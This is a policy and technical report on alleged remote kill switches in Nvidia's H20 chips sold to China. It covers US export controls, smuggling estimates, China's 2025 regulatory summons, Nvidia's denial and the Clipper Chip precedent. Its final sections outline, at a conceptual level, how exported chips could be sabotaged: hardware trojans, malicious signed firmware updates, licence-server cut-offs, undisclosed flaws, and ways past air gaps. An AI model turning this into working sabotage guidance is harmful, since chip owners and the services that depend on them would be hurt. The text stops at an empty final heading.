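# Suspected remote kill switches in exported AI chips and the leverage they would give

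## Background: American AI chips, Chinese buyers and the fear of a switch

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens and which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. China was for years one of Nvidia's large markets. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nvidia sold $17 billion of products there in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, even after US export controls had reduced its sales.

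That trade raises a security concern, because a state that designs the chips its rival's AI runs on might be able to turn them off. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner stop a device remotely. If the maker hides it, it is also a backdoor, the general word for a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. A backdoor may allow spying, shutdown or both. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that any existed.

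### How an AI chip starts up

According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a chip consists of billions of components that store, move and process data. Data centres link thousands of AI chips together. A company's or country's compute is the total processing capacity it can use for AI. AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running very large amounts of data through it, and it benefits from fast calculation and fast links between chips. Inference is the later step, in which the finished model answers users. It often depends more on memory, because the chip has to read the model's numbers again for each small piece of text it produces.

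None of this can begin until several layers of software have loaded. Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts and controls its hardware. A driver is a program on the server through which the operating system gives the chip its work. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out the order for Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, including the Hopper generation to which the H20 belongs:

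1. The GPU receives power, and a small security processor inside it starts at once, running code that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. It works independently of the server's main processor.
2. The server loads the driver, which waits until the security processor has finished its own start-up.
3. The driver passes the security processor the memory address of the next piece of firmware, with a digital fingerprint of that firmware, a cryptographic key and a signature.
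4. The security processor checks the signature. If it is valid, the firmware runs, and in turn checks and starts the larger program that manages the GPU.
5. The driver can now send the chip work.

Ampere chips, the previous generation, went through more stages, starting with signed firmware in the graphics card's memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*.

A signed update is new firmware or software that a chip accepts only with the maker's cryptographic signature. Producing that signature requires the maker's secret key, so a signed update for an Nvidia chip has to come from Nvidia or from somebody who has obtained its key. Whoever holds the key therefore controls the chip's low-level behaviour. The signature requirement protects the owner against criminals who want to install altered firmware, but it also stops the owner from writing a replacement,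 so the owner has to take Nvidia's version largely on trust.

Every message in the start-up sequence passes between the GPU and the server it sits in, and none goes to Nvidia. A server behind an air gap, meaning one cut off from outside networks, can therefore start its chips in the same way. Anyone who wanted to stop a chip from another country would need something more, such as a network route to the machine, an update that the owner's own staff install, or a condition already inside the chip. One such condition would be an expiring licence, a signed permission without which the chip slows or stops after a set time or amount of work. A hardware trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture, would sit beneath the firmware, where signature checks on software do not reach.

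Attestation, another mechanism that recurs in the debate, is a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the state of its software. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines the steps for Hopper chips. The checker generates a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and asks the chip for a report. The chip returns signed measurements of its software. The checker confirms that the signature traces back to a valid certificate and compares the measurements with reference values. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the hardware model, whether the firmware and driver versions match the reference files, and whether secure start-up is on. A good result shows that a chip is running the software Nvidia published, but not that this software is harmless.

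### Tracking, spying, disabling and refusing

Public debate about the H20 has often conflated four powers: tracking a chip, spying through it, disabling it, and refusing to sell or support more chips. These require different mechanisms, and a chip could allow one without the others.

Tracking means learning where a chip is. Location verification is any method of checking that an exported chip is at the location given in its licence or sales record. An outsider who receives a chip's position learns something about its owner's business, but the chip keeps working and the owner's data and models can stay private.

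Spying through a chip requires much more than shutting it down does. The intruder needs access to what the chip is processing and a way to send the results out through the owner's network, preferably for a long time and without anyone noticing.

Disabling a chip takes an incoming command or a condition set in advance, but it doesn't require data to leave the building, as spying does. The owner will notice as soon as the work stops. An air gap that blocks a spy's outgoing data would also block an incoming command, but it would not stop a timer already in the hardware.

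Refusing to sell or support chips requires no access to them, and it is the only one of these powers that the US government has openly used on Nvidia's customers. Nvidia told investors in its May 2026 quarterly report that sanctions and export controls after the invasion of Ukraine had blocked its products, services and support from entering Russia. After such a cut-off, a customer's existing chips keep working, but the customer loses access to the next generation and to the maker's repairs, spare parts and updates.

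A designer could also combine these powers. In the same report, Nvidia warned that Washington might add conditions to export licences, including "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms" that could disable or impair a GPU if they detected an unauthorised location, use or configuration. Nvidia has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of such mandates, and it was describing a possible future rule. It also repeated that its current GPUs, including the H20, have no built-in vulnerabilities of the kind China's government had asked about. Still, the warning helps explain why a Chinese regulator might associate a tracking proposal with a kill switch.

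### Export controls and smuggling

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. A company must get a licence before it can ship chips above certain technical thresholds to certain countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the thresholds cover a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, and a separate register, the Entity List, names foreign organisations that need licences for a wider range of goods. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan. BIS introduced the main limits on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Until January 2026 its default was to refuse applications for high-performance AI chips; it now judges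 them case by case under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

A licence governs a chip's sale, but the chip can be moved afterwards. The Congressional Research Service noted that BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed buyers in China. Unlicensed buyers have a strong reason to hide. In June 2025, while Washington was debating the H20, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 through 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both estimates rely partly on extrapolation from known cases, but customs records offer a separate hint of smuggling.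 According to data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

Paper records and visits to data centres have also come into doubt. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. They allegedly used false documents to divert servers to China and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool helps detect smuggling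 but that no company could stop it alone.

This problem made Washington want to know where the chips are. If an auditor can mistake a dummy server for a real one, a signal from the chip itself looks attractive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged BIS to encourage chip geolocation in the same paper that called for a halt to H20 shipments. In May 2025, two House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms in exported high-end chips. The stated purpose of both proposals was to catch diversion, which gives Chinese regulators little reason to feel reassured.

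BIS has since extended its controls to cover who uses the chips as well as where they are. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries, including from neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS, citing the risk of diversion, now also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users. A Chinese company that rents chips has less reason to fear a switch in them, since the data centre's operator can already cut off its access by closing its account.

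### The H20

Nvidia designed a series of chips to stay within the American limits. When the October 2022 rules restricted its A100 and H100, it offered China the A800 and H800, which differed mainly in having a slower link between chips. The A800's link ran at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023. The following month Nvidia announced the H20, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a modified H100 with fewer processing cores and with high-bandwidth memory.

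The H20's weakness depends on the task. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that the H200, a better Nvidia chip of the same generation, has more than six times its processing power. That gap severely limits the H20 in training. In inference, where memory matters more, IFP put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100, a chip the US had already banned from China. IFP was arguing for a ban on the H20 too, and the percentage would vary with the model and how it was run. But Nellis and Freifeld also described the H20 as competitive at inference with some of the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

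Chinese companies bought the H20 mainly for inference. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were increasing their orders in early 2025 as demand grew for the low-cost models of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, Nellis and Freifeld reported. Although the H20 is best at inference, its owners can use it for other work, and some H20s were probably used for training. IFP said that Tencent had installed them in a facility where it trained a large model.

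On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. It cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer, since the H20 kept its fast connections to memory and to other chips. In practice the requirement was a ban. Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the charge was $4.5 billion and that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter.

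The block lasted about three months. Verdict reported that on 14 July Nvidia announced it had the US government's assurance that licences would be granted. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that senior Democrats and the Republican chair of the House committee on China objected, the senators because they said such chips gave China capabilities that its own chips could not. Nvidia was expecting to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s. Nvidia dates the first licences to August, so the renewed trade had not begun when the CAC issued its summons on 31 July, and the H20s in use in China were ones that buyers had acquired before the April block or through other channels.

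## China's 2025 summons of Nvidia and the evidence behind it

On 21 July 2025, ten days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, warned in a WeChat article that makers of some foreign chips, smart devices and software might have planted backdoors during design or production. A maker could then send a signal to switch on a camera or microphone, or to make the device collect data and send it back. According to Chinascope's *China’s Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech ‘Backdoors’*, the ministry was also concerned about the remote maintenance functions that manufacturers build in for after-sales service, and about attackers adding backdoors through updates. It urged organisations that handle classified information to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

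In Chinascope's summary, the ministry names no company, and its examples are of spying. An H20 sits in a server and has no camera or microphone. The remark about updates is more relevant to AI chips, because a signed update from the maker can change how a chip behaves long after it is sold.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan the same week. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reproduces the passage that caught attention in China. The administration asked the Commerce Department, working with White House science and security staff, to explore "new and existing location verification features" to keep AI chips out of countries of concern. The passage is about smuggling and does not mention shutting chips down. Still, the word "existing" was awkward for Nvidia, because a reader in Beijing could take it as official confirmation that the chips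 already had some form of location verification.

### What the CAC asserted

In its brief notice of 31 July, as translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC said recent disclosures had exposed serious security issues in Nvidia's chips. It said US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported advanced chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

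The state news agency Xinhua worded the opening more cautiously in English. In its version, which ran as China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), Nvidia's chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks". Whether the CAC was making its own accusation or passing one on therefore depends partly on the translation. The CAC does not claim in either version that anyone had found a backdoor by taking an H20 apart or watching its network traffic. It also does not state that the "mature" technologies were present in the H20, and engineers may know how to build a remote shutdown without having put one into a particular product.

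The CAC did not name its American experts. The closest match is in a Reuters article from almost three months earlier, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites the same article in explaining the CAC's concern. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Reuters quoted one of them by name, Tim Fist, a former engineer who directed emerging technology policy at IFP, which also called for a halt to H20 shipments. Fist expected tracking to show roughly which country a chip was in.

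If this Reuters article was the CAC's source, the CAC paraphrased it reasonably on tracking, though Reuters added that nobody had yet put the technology into broad use. The article undercuts the CAC's claim about shutdown. Foster also wanted rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but Reuters reported that this would be technically more complex than checking location. Foster said only that it was time to ask chip makers how they would implement it, which does not suggest that the technology was mature. The CAC may have had other experts in mind, and it has not confirmed any link to the article. But on the available evidence, it seems to have stretched a claim about tracking to cover a kill switch.

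Chinese commentators argued that a backdoor was possible. The technology columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted by Asia Times, reasoned that Nvidia might already have added location tracking, because all its computing chips have private areas of encrypted data where a backdoor could sit. Another writer cited Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, as saying that malicious code can enter a chip during manufacturing, packaging or testing. For these reasons, a buyer would struggle to rule out a backdoor, but they are not evidence that anyone installed one. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted after the summons that the public had seen no evidence for the accusation.

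The CAC does not appear to have published a technical finding since then or announced that it has closed the matter. Jensen Huang said in Taiwan on 22 August that Nvidia had "put to rest" the question of backdoors, but also that he hoped its answer to the Chinese government "will be sufficient" (Kurtenbach, 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*). Talks with Beijing were evidently still going on. Nvidia was still repeating its denial to investors in May 2026.

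### The legal basis, and how a summons differs from a review

Chinese regulators often call companies in for a talk, a procedure known as *yuetan*. The CAC based this one on "relevant provisions" of three laws without giving article numbers, and Geopolitechs identified the ones that fit:

- Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law lets authorities at provincial level or above summon the legal representative or the chief responsible person of a "network operator" when they discover a significant security risk or an incident.
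- Article 44 of the Data Security Law lets them summon organisations or individuals when data processing carries a significant risk.
- Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies to those who process personal information, and it also lets the regulator make them commission an outside compliance audit.

Under all three laws, the regulator can summon a company once it finds a significant risk, without first proving a violation. The laws are not an exact fit for Nvidia. A company that sells chips to Tencent does not obviously operate Tencent's network or process its users' personal data, so the Data Security Law, which is worded more broadly, probably suits the case best.

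A summons by itself is usually not an administrative penalty under Chinese law, and the penalties for related violations are small. A company that fails to fix a security defect in its product, or to tell users and the authorities about it promptly, faces a warning and an order to correct the defect. If it refuses, or if harm results, the fine is between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, and its managers could face fines of up to 100,000 yuan each. The maximum company fine is about $70,000, and Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter that spring.

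The main threat was that a cybersecurity review might follow, because the ruling from a review can close part of the market. China set up its review system in April 2020. Some companies must apply for a review, such as online platforms that hold the personal data of more than a million users and want to list their shares abroad. In other cases the government starts one. Any of 13 member bodies, including the Ministry of State Security and the police ministry, can raise a concern that a product affects national security, but the Cybersecurity Review Office needs approval from a central Communist Party commission before it can begin a review.

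Micron, an American maker of memory chips, is the main precedent. The CAC announced a review of its products on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that they had failed it. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, had to stop buying from Micron, and some removed its chips from their supply chains. Private companies outside the category became wary too. Micron lost enough Chinese revenue that the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader raised the matter with the Chinese government. Intel has faced only a call for a review from an officially backed industry association, and Geopolitechs reported no substantial government action against it.

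On 31 July 2025 Nvidia's position was much closer to Intel's than to Micron's, because Chinese officials had not publicly used the words "cybersecurity review" about it. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) pointed out that a summons can end with no further action, as Walmart's had after a meeting that March. Experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* saw the meeting as early-stage supervision, distinct from the formal antitrust investigation of Nvidia that a different agency had opened in December 2024. This restraint gave Nvidia only limited protection, because Beijing could discourage purchases informally, and by August it was doing so.

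### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia answered on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The next day *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, ran a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" GIXtools' *China demands ‘security evidence’ from Nvidia over H20 chip backdoor fears* quotes the commentary's examples of what a triggered backdoor might do: an electric car loses power on the highway, a screen goes black during remote surgery, and phone payments fail at a supermarket checkout. H20s sit in data centres, so a shutdown could have such effects only if the car, hospital or shop depended on one of those data centres at that moment. *People's Daily* also rejected Nvidia's denial as insufficient and demanded "convincing security evidence". This required Nvidia to prove that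 its chips had no backdoor, and whether any chip maker could prove that is a hard technical question.

Nvidia replied more fully on 5 August, when its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a blog post in English and Chinese titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post mixes claims about what Nvidia's chips contain with claims about what they should contain, sometimes within one sentence, as when Reber writes that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

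Reber states as fact that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches, and he repeats the denial at the end of the post in the words of its title. Such a categorical denial carries some weight, because the discovery of a switch would ruin Nvidia's business in China and damage it everywhere else. But the post contains no evidence for it. Reber recommends rigorous internal testing and independent validation as general principles, without presenting a test result or an outside audit of the H20. The denial also covers only the chips as they are, not what a future signed update could do or what Nvidia would do if a government ordered it to produce one.

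Nvidia may also be sincere but mistaken. Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, to show how quickly governments and industry unite to repair a vulnerability once researchers find it. But those flaws had been in widely used processors for years without their makers noticing, so a maker's honest belief that its hardware is clean is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Most of the post argues that GPUs should not have kill switches, and this part is directed at Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company was urging US policymakers to abandon proposals for tracking or disabling features in hardware, and CPO Magazine likewise took American lawmakers to be the main audience. Reber mainly argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. If a secret signal can stop a GPU, anyone who steals or discovers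 that signal can stop it too, and Nvidia's GPUs are also used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar. He compares a mandated switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. This is a serious argument against building a kill switch, but it has little bearing on whether one exists, since governments and companies have built unwise things before.

Reber also distinguishes hardwired controls from software that customers choose to use. Supporters of a GPU kill switch sometimes cite the functions that let people find or erase a lost phone, and Reber replies that those are optional and under the user's control. A later Nvidia tool is consistent with that distinction. According to The Decoder, citing Reuters, it can show which country a chip is operating in, and customers can choose whether to install it. The tool is harder to reconcile with Huang's statement in May 2025, reported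 by Asia Times, that finding AI chips after their sale was impossible. It uses security functions already present in the GPUs, which suggests that Foster and the experts Reuters consulted were broadly right about tracking, but it does not support the claim about remote shutdown.

### The Clipper Chip

Reber cited the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration introduced in 1993, as a historical lesson. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had developed it to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them through key escrow, in which the authorities keep a copy of each device's secret key. The administration did not require manufacturers to use the chip, which cost roughly $16 to $26, and few adopted it besides AT&T.

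In 1994 a researcher showed a simple way to defeat the scheme. According to CPO Magazine, the authentication step relied on a 16-bit hash, a short check value computed from the data. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 (2¹⁶) values, so a computer could keep submitting forged data until some of it passed. Users could then still encrypt their messages while shutting the NSA out. The government dropped the project in 1996.

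Reber cites the Clipper Chip as evidence that official backdoors endanger users and destroy their trust. The history supports his point about trust, since hardly anyone adopted the chip. It gives weaker support to his point about danger, because the flaw that CPO Magazine describes let users evade government access and did not give criminals a way in. The Clipper Chip was also a public proposal about reading messages, whereas the CAC was asking about a secret means of stopping a processor.

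The comparison can also help China's case, because a Chinese official could fairly answer that the American government once designed a chip with a built-in way around its owner's control and tried to get industry to sell it. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, argued along those lines on 10 August. According to Tech Edition's *Nvidia’s H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors*, the account cited an American surveillance initiative from 1992 as well as the tracking bill of May 2025. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that the account asserted a hardware backdoor could give Nvidia's chips a "remote shutdown" function and called the H20 neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. The account concluded that consumers could choose not to buy the chip. Complaints about speed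 and energy use have nothing to do with sabotage, and they make the article look more like a campaign against the product than a security warning.

### Beijing's motives

The CAC's motive for summoning Nvidia cannot settle whether the H20 has a kill switch, because a regulator's concern can be true or false whatever its reasons for raising it. But if the CAC had reasons to act even without a technical discovery, the summons is only weak evidence of a switch.

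One reading is that officials were truly worried. Sources close to the CAC told Chen that the regulator was concerned the United States might one day disable Nvidia chips remotely, and wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chip firms. Officials could have had that fear even if the H20 contained no kill switch, and it makes sense as a response to the AI Action Plan and the bills in Congress. Later restrictions also fit this reading. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that official notices discouraged H20s most strongly for government and national security work, by state enterprises and private companies alike. Officials who cared only about helping Chinese chip makers would have had less reason to single out that work.

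The timing counts somewhat against this reading. H20s had been on sale in China since late 2023. The Reuters article and the Chip Security Act both dated from May, and the bill had not advanced in Congress. Yet the CAC acted only at the end of July, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let sales resume. The H20s already running in Chinese data centres would have posed the same danger in June, even if the CAC saw no urgency while the American ban was keeping new chips out. The summons also came at a politically tense time. Cimpanu (2025), in *China with the accusations again*, noted that the CAC made a second public accusation that week, alleging that the United States had used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft software to steal Chinese military secrets.

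Support for Chinese chip makers explains the timing better. On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that America sold China only its "fourth best" chip and that the strategy was to keep China reliant on American technology. Chinese officials found the remarks insulting, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The CAC then joined the state planning agency and the industry ministry in pushing companies harder towards domestic chips. Notebookcheck reports that within a week of the remarks the CAC told firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds. If that is right, the regulator was already discouraging purchases before it asked Nvidia for an explanation. A source close to the regulators, quoted by Fudzilla, said Lutnick's remarks gave them "one more reason"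 to promote Chinese chips, which implies that they were already doing so.

These outlets all appear to draw on the *Financial Times* and its anonymous sources, so their agreement adds little. But other evidence fits the story. The Ministry of State Security had recommended domestic chips ten days before the summons. According to Tech Edition, the Chinese research firm ICwise, in a note it later removed, interpreted the CAC's action partly as a reminder to companies not to depend too heavily on one chip. Wang argued that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, and that Chinese firms stayed with Nvidia for its higher bandwidth and for CUDA, the software platform their programs run on. Customers who prefer a foreign product for such reasons will not switch out of patriotism alone, and a security doubt gives them, or their managers, a reason to accept the inconvenience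 of switching.

The argument that the summons was a bargaining move rests mostly on its timing. American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported on the second day that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from its Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. China summoned Nvidia two days later. Chen thought that by opening an inquiry while letting sales continue, China was presenting itself as a buyer that could walk away.

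The two sides also disagreed about who had wanted the chip. Huang told reporters that Chinese officials had for some time urged Nvidia to obtain the licences, while China's commerce ministry denied that Washington had lifted the ban at China's request. If the H20 was an American concession, China might have to offer something in return, but less if its own regulator considered the chip dangerous. However, no public report links the summons to a particular demand, and the summons came after the Stockholm round had ended. Chen also expected H20 sales to major Chinese technology companies to stay strong. Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government reported official notices against buying H20s, which look more like a lasting change of policy than a bargaining threat.

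## Ways an exported chip could be disabled from afar

The CAC called Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology mature but did not describe how it would work. An outside party could in principle stop an AI chip through a hardware trojan, a signed update, software that depends on a licence server, an undisclosed flaw, or an expiring licence. Only some of these routes need the maker's help, and an air gap blocks only some of them.

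### Channel, trigger and effect

Any remote shutdown needs a channel, a trigger and an effect. The channel is how the outside party reaches the chip. It can be a network connection, a file that an engineer brings into the building on a memory stick, or the supply chain, if the chip was delivered with a circuit already inside it. The trigger is the event to which the chip responds, such as a command, a date or a counter reaching zero. The effect may be that the chip halts, slows down, fails to start or produces wrong results.

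People sometimes mistake evidence of one part of a kill switch for evidence of a complete one. Nvidia's opt-in monitoring software for data centres, for example, sends measurements from each GPU system to a cloud service outside the customer's building, so it provides a communication channel. But Nvidia says the software only reads data and cannot change how a GPU is configured. If that is accurate, someone who took over the cloud service would learn a lot about the chips but could not use the software to disable them.

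Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a remote off-switch is reliable only if it works by withholding permission the chip needs to keep running. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and so can block a "stop" command, but cannot produce a permission that only somebody else can sign. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver has to keep holding. Petrie (2025) chose this design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

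This argument holds only if the owner suspects a switch. A secret switch can still rely on a command, because an owner who doesn't know about the switch has no reason to block the command. However, it would probably work well only once, since other owners would disconnect their machines as soon as they heard about it.

### Stopping a chip and corrupting its results

A chip that goes dead attracts attention within minutes, but a chip could also keep running and return slightly wrong answers. Petrie treats this as a separate danger, and says nobody should be able to use the circuits in the off-switch design to block legitimate work, secretly send out data or "manipulate computations".

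Quietly corrupting a chip's results could do more damage than shutting it down because the corruption could continue for months. A company might end up with a worse model and spend weeks looking for the cause in its data or code. Manufacturing defects also sometimes make processors give wrong answers without an error message, so a few bad results would not prove sabotage.

Corrupting a chip's calculations is hard to target. Training tolerates a fair amount of random error, and large errors tend to crash the run, which exposes the tampering. To spoil a model in a chosen way, an attacker would have to know what the chip was calculating. Corruption is also a poor basis for threats, because an owner who hears the threat will start checking results. A visible shutdown would be more useful to a state seeking concessions.

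Owners can look for corruption by repeating part of the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random recomputation to confirm that a chip performed the operations its user declared, and the same method would catch many false results. If a fraction *p* of results is wrong and the owner rechecks *m* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With one wrong result in 10,000, about 30,000 checks give a 95% chance. The second calculation has to run on a chip without the same fault. If the corruption occurs only with very rare inputs, *p* is too small for sampling to help much.

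### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is inserted in the supply chain, so the chip already contains the means of shutting it down when the owner first switches it on.

A kill-switch circuit could be tiny. Petrie estimates that a block able to check signed licences needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, about one two-millionth of the 80 billion in an H100. Chip designers routinely include circuit blocks from other companies, so an attacker could add the circuit at any of several companies. An American agency would need a collaborator at Nvidia, at one of those suppliers or at the factories in Taiwan, and would have to keep the circuit secret from everybody else who reviews the design.

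An air gap would block a remote command to a trojan but would not stop a built-in timer. It might not stop a trigger hidden in ordinary-looking data either, because the owner's staff could carry that data across the gap.

The owner cannot remove a circuit from finished silicon, but the chip might work again if the attacker designed the circuit to re-enable it on a second trigger. A circuit that burned out microscopic fuses would disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues suggest such fuses as an optional response to physical tampering, but would keep them separate from the chip's other controls so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

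A hardware trojan leaves no trace in software until it is triggered, and a buyer would have great difficulty finding it in the silicon. But the circuit remains in every copy of the chip as permanent evidence, and a laboratory that finds it once can tell everyone else where to look. The attacker would also need to limit the trojan to its intended targets. Nvidia made the H20 for China, which would make a China-only trojan easier to arrange, but a trojan in circuits that the H20 shares with the H100 would also be in American data centres, where anyone who discovered the trigger could use it.

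### Signed updates and revoked keys

A signed update could disable a chip only if someone with Nvidia's key signed it and the owner's staff installed it. The staff could install it without knowing it was harmful, since a valid signature does not reveal what the code does. The update could stop the chip at once, or it could contain a shutdown date so that machines updated in different weeks all stopped together.

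An air gap makes it slower to disable chips through a firmware update, but does not prevent it. Staff at isolated sites still bring in patches because old firmware has known flaws. They can test an update on a few machines first, but a week-long test will not reveal a shutdown set to trigger next year. An owner can also refuse all updates, which leaves the flaws unfixed.

Rollback protection makes a harmful update harder to undo. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept in a counter that can only go up. Makers use this to stop attackers from reinstalling an old version with a known security flaw. But if a harmful update raises the counter, the owner can no longer return to the earlier, working version. Recovery would then require another signed update from the maker and a chip that can still load it.

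Key revocation works similarly. The maker marks one of its signing keys as no longer trusted, and the chip then rejects firmware signed with that key. Makers need this ability in case someone steals a key. The revocation notice still has to reach the chip, usually as part of an update, so revocation gives the maker no additional way to reach chips in an isolated building.

A disabling update signed with the maker's key leaves the clearest evidence of who was responsible of any route. The owner has a copy of the update, and anyone with the maker's public key can verify the signature. Nvidia could say that its key was stolen or that the fault was an accident, but it could hardly deny that its key had signed the file. A government that ordered such an update would probably have to accept that it would become public.

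### Licence servers

Some commercial software runs only after a licence server, a computer that tracks what customers have paid for, confirms that the customer may use it. The vendor can stop the software by refusing the next confirmation. Nvidia licenses some of its software this way, notably the product that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. Running a whole GPU with the ordinary driver requires no such licence.

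The licensing terms are in the contract, so the vendor and customer both know about them. Vendors often let customers with isolated systems run a licence server on their own premises or load a licence file with an end date. An air gap then prevents the vendor from cancelling early, but the licence still expires on time. When a licence is refused, the refusal appears in error messages and logs. The vendor can restore service in minutes by issuing a new licence.

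This method stops a program but leaves the chip working. The owner can switch to other software, although that may take months if engineers have built a system around the licensed product. Owners can also create such a dependency themselves. Nvidia offers a remote attestation service that confirms the integrity of its GPUs. A company that sets its machines to wait for the service's approval before starting sensitive work would have to change that setting if the service became unavailable.

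### Undisclosed flaws

A data-centre server runs a lot of code besides the AI model, including the chip's firmware, its driver and the software of the management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its firmware remotely. Someone who knows of a serious flaw in this code might be able to stop the server without the maker's cooperation or knowledge.

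That independence makes the route attractive to intelligence agencies. Other states and criminals can also use it, so it gives the exporting country no special power unless the maker tells it about flaws before repairing them. Most attacks of this kind need a network connection, so an air gap stops them unless somebody inside the building helps or infected files arrive on portable storage.

The effects of an attack through a software flaw range from a crash that a restart fixes to overwritten firmware that may require a technician at every server. The attack can leave behind malicious files, odd log entries and records of network traffic. The flaw usually looks like an honest mistake, and often is one. A buyer who finds it cannot easily tell whether a programmer introduced it by accident, planted it on purpose, or left it unfixed on someone's instructions.

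The chip's owner may also patch a flaw without knowing that anyone was relying on it, and the attacker may learn of the patch only when the attack fails. A government could hold a flaw in reserve for a war, but it could not be sure that the flaw would still work.

### Expiring licences in the published designs

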